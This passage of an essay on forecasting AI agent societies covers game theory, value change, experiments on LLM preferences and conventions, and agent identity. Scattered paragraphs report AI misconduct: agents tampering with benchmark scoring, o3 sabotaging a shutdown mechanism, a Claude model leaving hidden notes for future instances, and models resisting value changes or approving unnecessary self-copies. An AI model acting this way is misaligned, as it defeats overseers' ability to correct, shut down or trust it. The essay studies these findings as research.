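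The folk theorem still excludes some outcomes. An agent that can guarantee itself 1 unit a day averages at least that in every equilibrium. Other assumptions narrow the range further. If each day matters only a tenth as much as the day before, no later reward can make up for the unit or more that an agent loses by sharing today, so both agents always hoard. But Christiano argued that the agents left after competition would be patient, and the theorem allows the most outcomes for patient agents.

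Shared values help more. Both agents might care only about the total, as copies of a program computing digits of pi might. In that case, an agent that shares raises the day's total from 5 to 6 if the other also shares, and from 2 to 5 if the other hoards, so each has a reason to share regardless of what the other does that day.

### Agents that expect different equilibria

Where many equilibria exist, agents may fail to reach any of them. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats AI deployment as a game in which each developer chooses which agent to deploy. Ideally, the agents would produce the best outcome by some agreed measure of total benefit and fairness, and no developer would gain by switching to a different design. But there may be many combinations of agents from which no developer would gain by switching, and developers may disagree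 about which is best.

Suppose one developer builds an agent for the unequal pattern above, in which its agent may hoard on even days. Another builds an agent that shares until the other hoards. The two designs belong to different equilibria. On the first day both agents share. On the second, the first agent hoards and gets 5 units. On the third, it shares again, but the other agent has begun to hoard in response. The first agent treats this as a violation, so from the fourth day both hoard for ever. Each then gets 1 unit a day, although both developers built agents that could cooperate.

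Agents can also fail to agree because they have different priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. Suppose one agent demands 30 units and threatens to destroy 50 if it is refused. The victim should pay only if it thinks the threat is more than 60% likely to be real. Both agents then see evidence that is three times as likely if the threat is real as if it is a bluff. A victim that started at 10% should move to 25% and refuse to pay. But if the threatening agent assumes that the victim started at 90%, it will expect the victim to have reached 96% and to pay. The threat may then be carried out and 50 units destroyed, even though both agents followed Bayes' rule.

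Developers could prevent some of these failures by choosing an equilibrium together before deploying anything. Clifton points out that an equilibrium works as a self-enforcing contract, because each agent wants to play its part if it expects the others to play theirs. A forecaster who expected such an agreement could rule out the worst outcomes, but would still have to predict which equilibrium the developers would choose.

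### Values that change

All these models hold the agents' values fixed. Most societies long treated slaves and women as morally inferior to property-owning men, and that view lost its dominance only over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. A forecaster in 1750 who foresaw every later invention but assumed that values would not change would have had no reason to expect people to abolish slavery on moral grounds.

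In *Axiological Futurism*, the philosopher John Danaher complains that people who study the future often expect great changes in technology but little change in values. He proposes a systematic study of what future humans and their successors might value, named after axiology, the theory of what is good and bad. The study would map the possible values and the routes a civilisation might take among them. Danaher accepts that futurists are notorious for getting things wrong, and offers the map as a way to plan for different scenarios without trying to predict which will happen.

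A sceptic might object that we can't even imagine values very different from ours, because we see everything through our own. Danaher replies that historians of science can work out what it was like to believe that the Sun goes round the Earth without believing it themselves. Anthropologists do something similar with other cultures. This is a good answer for human values, but anthropologists have much in common with the people they study, and nobody has yet shown that the same skill would work on a mind that can merge with its neighbours.

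The number of possibilities is a more serious problem. Danaher lists ten things that a set of values might count as good, including pleasure, knowledge, friendship and money. They can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. Combining these rankings with three possible scopes of moral concern (all humans, all sentient beings or all living things) and two possible goals (producing as much good as possible or giving everyone enough) gives nearly 22 million combinations. Some possible value systems are absurd, such as one Danaher mentions in which the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees.

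Hopster argues in *Future value change* that a map of possibilities is not useful without a test of which ones are realistic. To pass, a possibility must be consistent with what we know, and there must also be a positive reason to take it seriously, such as a historical precedent or a plausible mechanism. A world devoted to scratching knees fails this test because nobody has offered a precedent or a mechanism for it.

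Hopster also thinks Danaher relies too much on existing lists of goods. Sustainability became a widely held value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and doesn't seem to reduce to anything on Danaher's list. Values can also fade, as in England, where people once attached great moral importance to whether someone's parents were married and now attach almost none. Hopster suggests that values often develop in response to problems of living together, so forecasters should ask what problems a future society will face. In a society of copies, they might expect new values about who may make a copy and whether each copy should have a vote.

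Hopster's test may rule out fewer values for AI systems than for people. Key-collecting has no precedent as the supreme value of a human society, but the chest-opening agent that learned to pursue keys for their own sake shows how training could give a machine that value. Training that accidentally rewarded something as pointless as scratching knees could make that a machine's value too. The test still helps because it directs attention to how agents acquire their values, but a forecaster who relied on human precedents alone would rule out values that AI systems could have.

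### Details, broad features and probabilities

Sceptics often conflate three claims: that nobody can predict the details of a future society, that nobody can predict its broad features, and that nobody can even assign probabilities to them. The first is by far the easiest to defend. AI Impacts gives the example of pinball, where the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times (5¹²) and is as large as a disk. Nobody, however intelligent, could predict the ball's path for longer than that, though anyone can predict that it will eventually roll to the bottom of the table.

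Vinge's and Popper's arguments are strong against detailed forecasts for the same reason, but a broad forecast can still be right after many surprises if they all lead to the same outcome. The theorems about rational agents are more damaging, because how a society divides its resources is a broad feature, and rationality alone can allow almost any division.

We may also be able to predict some broad features of such societies without learning what we want to know. In the discussion by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities while an economist observed only a modest rise in national income. The economist might have forecast that rise accurately without foreseeing what happened to the people.

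An outcome that nobody can predict can still be given a probability. Nobody can say which of two equally good chess players will win, but if one of them must win, 50% each is a reasonable estimate, and records of similar games can support it. No such records exist for societies of emulations. Hopster draws on debates about climate change to suggest that, when uncertainty is this deep, estimating the likelihood of each scenario may not help people decide what to do. It may be more useful to identify realistic outcomes that would be especially harmful.

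Some go further and want to do without prediction. Bostrom cites Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who argue that preparing for the future requires knowledge and a capacity to learn, not accurate forecasts. He calls the extreme view that we should abandon prediction misguided. Even people who intend to learn as they go must decide what to watch for and which mistakes would be too serious to learn from by making them. Hopster's approach also involves rough probabilities, since dismissing a possibility because it has no serious chance of happening means judging its probability to be low.

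## Whether findings about people hold for AI agents

Researchers can now settle some of these disputes by running experiments designed for people on AI agents and seeing which findings hold. Most of the agents they test run on large language models, which are trained first to predict the next word of a text and then to be helpful.

One reason to expect economics to apply to AI agents is that economists model people as choosing the best available means to their goals, and developers train AI systems to do much the same. Another is that language models are trained on economics textbooks and many accounts of people buying, selling and saving. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, accept that AI agents differ from humans in their structure and needs, but hold that they face trade-offs and respond to incentives just as humans do.

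Hadfield and Koh advise against keeping existing economic models and simply relabelling the people in them as AI. They argue that there is little evidence on whether such models fit AI agents. In one set of tests of strategic reasoning, the best AI model of 2024 scored only 33% better than guessing, and few researchers had studied whether AI models hold stable beliefs. They also object that findings about one generation of AI models may not hold for the next, and the 2024 score is already out of date. Another problem is that no one can be sure what goal a trained system is pursuing. For example, a model trained to write insecure code also began to suggest hiring an assassin to a user who had trouble with a spouse.

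Their other objection, which matters most for societies, is that small differences between people and AI agents can grow when many agents interact. Suppose 10,000 shoppers each misjudge the value of a product, typically by $10. If their mistakes are independent and as often too high as too low, the average of their estimates will be off by about 10 cents, and the market price will hardly move. If the shoppers are copies of one program and share the same mistake, the product will sell as though it were worth $10 more or less than it is. An analyst who found that the program judges single products about as well as a person does could therefore still predict the wrong market price.

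### Evidence that models have coherent values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose the outcome they preferred, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

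They then looked for cycles like that of Omohundro's traveller, whose preferences among three cities ran in a circle. An agent that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1%. The researchers also tried to summarise each model's choices by giving every outcome x an average score μₓ and a spread σₓ, so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

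where Φ turns a gap in scores into a probability, using the bell curve. The scores predicted choices better for larger models. They also had some bearing on freer answers. When the question was open, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

Some of the values were disturbing. By these measurements GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

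### Evidence that they do not

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put survey questions to five leading models of the time. They changed only the presentation, for example by listing the possible answers in reverse or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries.

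They also repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o, using 11 countries. On a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, the model again ranked some nationalities above others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the middle every time.

The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones show the same mixture. A weakness of the earlier work is that models only said what they preferred and did not have to act on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start on whichever task they chose. On a set of everyday questions, more capable models had lower rates of cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Some models strongly favoured whichever option came in a particular position, and leaving those models out weakened the correlation to −0.60. For professional tasks, leaving them out weakened it to −0.25, too small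 to distinguish from chance.

The models Wang and colleagues studied avoided tedious work, and more capable models avoided it more. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and nearly always chose abstract reflection over helping with a practical problem. The study had no human comparison group, so it only suggests a resemblance to people who are bored at work. But developers had no commercial reason to create a dislike of tedious work, so a forecaster who inferred models' preferences from their developers' interests would not have predicted it.

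### How both results can hold

A study of investment choices helps to reconcile these findings. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered 12 models assets with different expected returns and risks. The models ranked assets consistently and almost never chose one that was worse in both respects. All of them disliked risk, as people usually do, though how much depended on the developer. Yet an asset's appeal could change with its place in the list or with the addition of a third asset that nobody should want. The order of the models' preferences was fairly stable. The strength of those preferences was not, but this affected the models' choices only when two options were nearly equal.

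Suppose a model scores each option and adds a bonus of 1 to whichever is listed first. Under the rule that Buchanan and Foster use, it picks the option with the higher total with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the gap between the totals. If one option is better by 3 before the bonus, the model picks it 98% of the time when it is listed first and 88% when it is listed second, so the model looks stable. If the option is better by only 0.2, those figures are 77% and 31%, so the model seems to have no settled view. A researcher who pools both orders will still find that the model picks the slightly better option 54% of the time, and enough such comparisons can produce a clear ranking of options between which the model is almost indifferent.

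Consistent choices alone also don't show that an agent cares about anything. A person forced to choose between strangers might always pick the one whose name comes first alphabetically. Their choices would never form a cycle, but they would probably choose "no preference" if they could.

However, GPT-4o's neutral answers do not prove that it values all lives equally, because it may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable reply. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny a preference when asked outright but still show it across many choices. To predict what a system will do, an analyst needs a test that resembles the real decision. The forced choice is more informative if the system must send the only ambulance to one of two addresses, while the scale with a midpoint is more informative if the system can refer the decision to a person.

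Some changes of answer are reasonable. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of film preferences, found that the larger models' rankings had a correlation of about 0.85 across similar wordings of the question. The correlation fell to about 0.3 when the models had to recommend films to a general audience, but a human critic would also change the list for that audience. Stability also differs between models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, a 2026 study of 30 models, varied the setting in which models chose between sooner and later rewards. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points and others' barely changed, so an analyst has to test each model separately.

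### Conventions among agents

People often settle on a shared convention, such as a greeting, without anyone organising it. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which two players at a time each pick a name and gain points if the names match. In human experiments, whole groups have come to use one name even though each player was only trying to match their current partner.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with groups of 24 agents, each of which could remember its last five rounds. The human finding held for all four models they tested. Each reached agreement, three of them within about 15 rounds.

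The agents favoured some names over others, though, even when each seemed neutral on its own. Agents based on one model, choosing between the letters Q and M, picked each about half the time in their first round. But an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, whereas an agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Such asymmetries pushed whole groups towards M. A developer who tested a single agent with no memories would not have detected this bias. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, a 2025 follow-up, found that interaction could also amplify or override the biases of individual agents.

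Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival name. In human experiments, such a committed minority could overturn a convention once it made up about 25% of the group. The AI agents also had a tipping point, but it ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and on which name was in use. *Indirect tipping*, a study from September 2026, notes that theories of social influence usually treat the tipping point as a property of the group and its rules, but that among language models it also depends on which convention is established and which one challenges it.

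More recent models still conform to the majority. The 2026 study *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* measured how likely agents were to adopt an opinion as it became more popular. It tested three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly, while the agents' own leanings mattered less.

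In most of these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead placed up to 100,000 agents on networks. Running a language model for every agent would have cost too much, so they used tables of how often each of four models chose each word for every possible set of memories. The technique is new, but it was applied to older models such as GPT-4o.

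In earlier human experiments, people who each had only four contacts failed to reach a common convention. The simulated agents usually succeeded, though they took up to 12 times as long on the sparsest networks as in a population where everyone could meet. The different results may reflect the length of the runs rather than a difference between people and machines, because the simulations could run for 100,000 rounds, longer than any human volunteer would play.

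The network also affected how easily a minority could overturn a convention. On the most unequal network, a committed minority typically needed to be 35% of the population if its members had few contacts, 16% if they were scattered at random, and 3% if they held the best-connected positions. In two cases, the network changed which word won. Large populations of GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" over "he" when all the agents could meet, but a population of 100,000 always settled on "he" when each agent had only four contacts. An analyst who knew exactly how every agent would behave, but not who talked to whom, could therefore still predict the wrong convention.

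### Prices, bargains and markets

Sellers who face each other repeatedly can keep prices high without making an agreement, because each knows that a price cut may start a price war. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent AI agents also learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence of the same effect at German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 onwards.

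However, pricing algorithms may arrive at high prices for a different reason than people who collude. If a program tries a lower price on a day when demand is weak, it may treat that price as a failure and never try it again, even though it would usually have earned more. Some researchers have found that making such programs experiment more pushes prices back towards the competitive level. A forecaster who saw only the prices might conclude that the theory of human collusion explained them, and then be wrong about what would bring them down.

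Findings on bargaining are also mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite one experiment in which language models bargained much as game theory predicts, and another in which some models got much better deals than others. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, infer from the second that people with more capable assistants would get better deals. Skilled human negotiators also get better deals, but most people negotiate over a house or a salary only a few times in their lives. Assistants might bargain far more often, and one that gained an extra 10 cents in each of 100 bargains a day would make its owner $3,650 richer after a year. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that very fast dealing could cause sudden collapses, as automated trading is thought to have done in the 2010 stock market "flash crash".

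Economists would expect AI shoppers to compare many offers, since reading another one takes them almost no effort. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some agents shopped on behalf of customers, and others sold on behalf of businesses such as Mexican restaurants. The agents could search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay.

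With ideal search, the best models came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers, much as economic theory predicts for a market with few obstacles. The benefit fell sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so a quick reply gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. People also settle for early offers, but usually to save effort, so a theory that explains the habit by the effort of searching would not have predicted it here.

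### Agents outside the laboratory

AI agents have also begun to interact where no experimenter controls the rules. Passaro and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social platform only for agents, where hundreds of thousands have formed communities with steeply hierarchical patterns of interaction. In Emergence World, an environment that runs continuously, groups of dozens have created and maintained shared institutions. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while working on a benchmark. They organised projects to tamper with its scoring, which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

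Human societies also have hierarchies, institutions and organised cheating. But outside an experiment, it is hard to tell how much of the pattern among AI agents comes from the agents themselves, and how much from their owners' instructions or from software that promotes popular posts. The hierarchy matters whatever its source. If a platform of 200,000 agents had the most unequal network that Passaro and colleagues tested, about 6,000 committed agents in the best-connected positions could overturn a convention, compared with 32,000 placed at random.

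### Simulated societies

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for people to try to forecast what a society will do. They usually start with descriptions of people based on a census or survey, and give a language model one description per agent, with an instruction to answer as that person would. They may also give each agent a memory. They then let the agents talk, trade or vote, and record the result. Mazeika and colleagues used American census data to build a simulated citizens' assembly in this way, and trained a model to share the assembly's preferences.

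Researchers usually check a simulation by comparing the agents' answers with those of real people, ideally on questions not used to build it. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer 180 survey questions as people from 15 countries. With a simple instruction, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. An instruction tuned on half of the data cut this to about twice as far, so another country's answers would still, on average, have been a better guide to a country's views than the models' answers.

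Newer models may imitate people better, but two 2026 papers still report problems. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* gave six models descriptions of a person's tastes in flights, apartments and hotels and asked what that person would prefer. The models' answers disagreed depending on whether they rated single items or compared pairs. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* calls language-model simulations of society "emerging but still unreliable" and cites advice to combine them with simpler models whose rules researchers can inspect.

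Even a perfect match with human data would not justify using such a simulation to forecast a non-human society, because the match shows only that the language model can imitate people in circumstances they have already met. Suppose 1,000 simulated voters reproduce the results of the last five elections, and the modeller then asks what would happen if each voter could make 100 copies of themselves. No election data cover that situation, so the model's answer can come only from what people have written about it, much of which is fiction.

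A simulation of a society of AI agents should be judged by whether its agents behave like the same agents in use, not by whether they resemble people. The agents in the naming game were themselves the subjects of the experiment, so their 2% tipping point was a finding about them. Adjusting them to tip at 25% would have matched people more closely but misrepresented the agents. Researchers can compare simulated agents with agents in use only for systems that already exist.

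Simulated agents can still suggest possibilities that people overlook. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) asked such agents to trace the consequences of four AI products, from chatbot companions to a hypothetical "death app". The agents produced 103 distinct risks to society at large. Human experts produced fewer and usually narrower risks, but other experts judged the human experts' risks more likely. These ratings measure how plausible the risks seem today, and nobody can yet check them against what happens.

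### Whether such models should predict at all

Long before language models, social scientists built agent-based models, in which many simulated agents follow written rules, and disagreed about their purpose. In 2008 Joshua Epstein listed 16 reasons other than prediction to build one, such as explaining how a pattern could arise or deciding which data to collect. Nicholas Thompson and Patrick Derr replied the next year that an explanation is only as strong as the predictions it supports.

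Part of the disagreement was about what "prediction" means. A prediction need not be an exact number, and the modeller Bruce Edmonds later proposed that a model predicts if it can reliably anticipate unknown data accurately enough to be useful. By that standard, "a convention will form" can count as a prediction even if the model cannot identify which one. But whether people find it useful depends on what they need to decide. Well-documented successes have been hard to find, and organisers had to cancel a competition to predict the 2018 Swedish election with such models.

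Complexity alone does not rule out prediction, though many modellers blame it. In one simple model, each cell in a row is on or off, and its next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have 2³ = 8 possible combinations of states, and a rule sets the next state for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some produce patterns so intricate that the only way to learn what comes next is to run them. Even so, an analyst with a long enough record could try all 256 rules, find the one that fits and run it forward.

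A model's predictions can fail if the rules change while the system is running. People change their institutions and develop new wants, so a model that fits the past can suddenly stop working. AI societies may change faster, because developers can replace every agent overnight with a new AI model. This is less of a problem for Epstein's other uses of models than for prediction. For example, a simulation can show that unbiased agents could produce a biased society. This helps developers decide what to test, even though it doesn't show that any particular society will be biased.

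### What the tests can tell a forecaster

Someone who assumed that AI agents would behave like people would have correctly predicted conventions, tipping points and high prices among rivals that compete repeatedly, but would have been wrong about the size of the tipping point and perhaps about why prices stayed high. This supports Hanson's claim that economics extends to strange agents more than it supports his more detailed forecasts, because forecasting wages or city sizes requires the right numbers as well as the right mechanism.

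The assumption of rationality predicts fairly well how AI agents rank outcomes, but it predicts badly how they respond to irrelevant details such as the order of a list. There is also some direct evidence on instrumental convergence. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, as Omohundro would expect. Hadfield and Koh describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. But Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models tended to dislike outcomes that gave them coercive power over others. Whether a model seeks power may therefore depend on what else it values, as Thorstad argued.

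Wang and colleagues found that models broadly agreed about which questions they would rather answer, which gives some support to the assumption that there will be only a few types of agent. But the models agreed less about professional tasks, and they chose different activities when they had free time and tools. Some drew fractals, for example, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to adopt whatever attitude to risk they specified. If owners can do the same, a single design could yield as many types of agent as there are customers.

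The results better support approaches that put less weight on motives. In every condition that Passaro and colleagues tested, and with every model, a minority needed the fewest members when it held the best-connected positions. The marketplace shows how selection might work. If real customers used such shoppers, businesses that replied first would grow at the expense of better ones, whatever their owners intended. These findings are also evidence against the view that nobody can say anything about a society of unfamiliar agents. However, some biases appeared only in groups, which is a reason to doubt predictions about a society based on tests of its individual members.

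All of this evidence is about particular products. Developers can change a model's preferences by training it further, and more capable models may recognise tests and behave differently in them. The trend towards more coherent preferences may continue, but, as Popper warned, a trend can end when the conditions behind it change. The agents in the controlled experiments also lacked most of the powers that make long-term forecasts difficult. They could not copy themselves, keep what they earned or rewrite their own goals. Researchers could add these powers one at a time and see which findings about people still hold, but they would still be testing only the models available at the time.

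## What counts as one agent, and how agents might organise

In the experiments on groups of AI agents, the researchers decided what counted as one agent. For example, each of the 24 players in the naming game was a separate run of a model with its own memory. Forecasters studying a society of software are given no such definition, so they may lack the list of players that game theory starts from.

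*The Pando Problem*, a 2025 post by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, takes its name from a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that share one root system. Each tree is an individual in the sense that you can cut it down without felling the others, but the whole grove is also a single organism. People are easier to count because a person's body, mind and ambition go together. Nobody who hears that Reinhold Messner climbed Everest asks which of the three reached the top. Software agents are harder to count because in software these can be separate.

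Kulveit warns that game theory's results depend heavily on how the analyst identifies the players. As an illustration, he suggests fencing one hand against the other with toothpicks, with a point for every hit. A real fight is hard to produce because one brain controls both hands. Safety plans that set AI systems against one another could fail for the same reason.

### The functional soup

Bostrom's "functional soup" is an extreme case of this problem. Suppose one program learns to negotiate, passes the skill and its memories of clients to a second program, and then takes on the second program's personality. An observer can no longer tell the two apart by their skills, memories or personality, but can still do so by their goals if one still works on digits of pi and the other on the square root of two.

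Bostrom suggests that for some purposes we should divide a population of agents into "teleological threads", each made up of the processes that serve the same final values. Keeping the same final values would then be a key part of survival, and losing a particular body or memory might matter little.

This division suits a forecaster who wants to count the parties to a bargain, since processes with the same goal have nothing to bargain over. But it requires knowing the agents' values, which are usually the hardest thing to observe. Some processes also have no clear place in it, such as a module that does arithmetic for both programs and belongs to neither thread. A million copies of a selfish person would form a million threads, because each copy wants things for itself.

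### One wage bargain, several lists of players

Suppose there are a million jobs, each worth $20 a day to an employer, and only copies of one AI model can do them. A copy costs $10 a day to run, employers compete for workers, and anyone can start more copies. The copies share weights, the numbers set during training. The wage depends on whether the copies bargain separately or together.

| What counts as one agent | How the bargain goes | Daily wage |
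|---|---|---|
| A running copy that wants income for itself | Spare copies undercut one another | About $10 |
| A conversation that ends with its task and cares about nothing later | It has no use for pay, so employers cover only the running cost | About $10 |
| A team of 1,000 copies that pools its income | Many teams undercut one another | About $10 |
| A set of weights, with every copy working for the same total | All the copies hold out together | Almost $20 |
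| A company that controls every copy | The company sets the price, whatever the copies want | Almost $20, which goes to the company |

The same programs doing the same work therefore earn either nothing beyond their running costs or nearly $10 million a day between them, depending on what counts as one agent. When the weights are the unit, employers cannot break the strike by starting more copies, because each new copy has the same reason to refuse. But if a hundred companies each controlled some of the copies, they would undercut one another and the price would fall back towards $10.

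Even copies with separate interests might bargain as a single agent. Kulveit suggests that similar programs could all refuse a low wage without communicating, by reasoning much as Oesterheld's distant cooperators do. The analyst would then need to know how the copies reason about one another as well as who gets the money.

The unit could also be a character, or persona. Kulveit points out that one set of weights could support both a polite assistant called Claude and a sneaky character called Fraud, and that developers could probably recreate a character by training a different model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers two ways of counting minds by persona. Under the first, a conversation contains a new mind whenever the model switches persona. Under the second, a persona is one mind across all the conversations in which the same running model adopts it.

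The best unit for counting agents depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, studies systems that people may come to see as deserving moral concern, and so counts the roles they play for users. One model that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds. By this count, there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. Someone forecasting wages who used that figure as the number of independent bargainers could be wrong by a factor of millions.

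### Superorganisms

Competition might favour a particular unit of agency. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", his term for groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

These groups' advantage comes from being able to delete members freely. They could give short tasks to temporary copies like Hanson's spurs. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over. They could also try different kinds of teaching or brain alteration on thousands of copies, keep the most productive, and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape such treatment.

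Deletion also keeps the group's values uniform. Before copying an emulation, the group could test its loyalties in staged situations and inspect its software. The copies' values might still diverge as they had different experiences, so the group would replace each copy with a fresh one before its values changed much. Members that trusted one another could then cooperate without courts. For instance, they could agree not to flood the market with copies of a valuable worker. Preventing this would otherwise require strict copyright enforcement.

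Shulman assumes some people would be willing to live this way. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone with this view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Because copies are easy to make, a few willing people would be enough to start a superorganism.

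In a market where wages are close to running costs, even a modest productivity advantage could let superorganisms displace ordinary emulations. If an ordinary emulation produces $11 a day and a member of a superorganism produces 20% more, the superorganism can pay up to $13.20 for the same hardware. Once competition between superorganisms pushes the rent above $11, emulations that depend on ordinary wages can't afford to run. A country could forbid superorganisms, but it might then fall behind one that allowed them.

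Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its rival by striking first but will lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. People who care about their own survival would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace the lost members with new copies, so it might regard the loss as routine.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values is hard. Families and teams manage it much better than nations do, and a mind's values may be too entangled with the rest of it to stay fixed while everything else adapts. A group that keeps returning to one saved mind also has trouble combining what its copies learn in different jobs. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist.

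He also thinks contracts could deliver most of the gains. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other people's copies, so extending those rights to copies of the same person would take little extra effort. He accepts that workers copied from one highly trained emulation could coordinate somewhat more easily, but sees no reason for this to spread to a whole civilisation.

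In Shulman's market, a small remaining advantage could still win, so Hanson can't answer him just by showing that contracts capture most of the gains. He must also show that keeping values uniform costs more than writing and enforcing contracts. For example, separate emulations win if uniform values cost 8% of output and contracts cost 3%, but the superorganism wins if those figures are reversed. Nobody can measure either cost for emulations, and both could change with the size of the group, so Shulman's argument supports larger groups of cooperating copies better than it supports a single group that takes over the world.

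### What current models identify with

Shulman also applied his argument to intelligent programs in general, in a seminar called *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. AI developers might not need to search for a mind that accepts deletion, because training can influence what a model regards as itself.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models to give different answers about what their "I" refers to. One version of each model learned to identify as its weights, and others as a single running instance, a whole family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues that described when the self continues or ends but included no desires or plans.

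In imaginary situations, each version was then more likely to reject a change that would end whatever it had learned to call itself. Rejections rose by 52 percentage points for the version that identified with the instance, 45 for the weights and 8 for the goal. Resistance to other changes mostly fell, so the training had redirected the models' resistance rather than making them resist every change more.

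Hao and Ho also proposed to each model that it be shut down and its work given to an identical deployment elsewhere. The untrained models agreed 47% of the time. Versions trained to identify with their weights agreed 74% of the time, those that identified with a goal 95%, and those that identified with one instance 11%. The weights and goal versions resemble members of Shulman's superorganism, while the instance versions resemble an emulation that wants to survive. All but the instance versions were also roughly three times as likely as the untrained models to approve an unnecessary copy of themselves.

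The untrained models called an identical deployment the same self in fewer than 1% of their answers. A forecaster could easily have guessed otherwise, because the two share their weights. But no model in the study faced actual deletion, and their answers may not predict what they would do. There is a little evidence from behaviour. Hadfield and Koh report that a Claude model in a safety test, expecting to lose its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself.

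An agent's identity can also shift while it is running. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examined long-running agents whose software stopped restating their assigned persona when a session resumed, although the conversation history was still available. Talking with people could keep the persona going, but a single automated check-in could lead an agent to identify itself as the underlying software. After normal conversation returned, only 1 of 18 such agents still spoke as the persona, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose software kept restating it. Some agents behaved appropriately even after the change, so their users might not have noticed it.

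### Agreements based on source code

Separate agents may still cooperate in ways that people cannot, because programs can let each other read how they will decide. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 3 units each if both share and 1 each if both hoard. If only one hoards, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If they meet only once, the threat of later retaliation cannot make them share.

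Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. One such program shares if the other program is identical to itself and hoards otherwise. Two copies of this program share and get 3 units each. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program hoards, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching alone, so the two programs form what the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a "program equilibrium" in 2004.

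This agreement is fragile because adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code makes the other defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. It proposes FairBot, a program that shares if and only if it can prove that the other program will share with it.

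It may seem that two FairBots would wait for each other forever, but they always share. Let A mean "the first program shares" and B mean "the second program shares", and write □S for "there is a proof of S". From the programs' code,

□A → B and □B → A

A proof that both share would also prove that each shares, so

□(A and B) → (A and B)

Martin Löb proved that if a suitable formal system can prove □S → S ("if S is provable, then S is true"), it can also prove S. Here S is the statement that both programs share, so that statement has a proof. Given enough time to search, each program finds the proof and shares. The two programs need not have the same code. No program can exploit FairBot by hoarding while FairBot shares, because FairBot shares only if it finds a proof that the other program shares.

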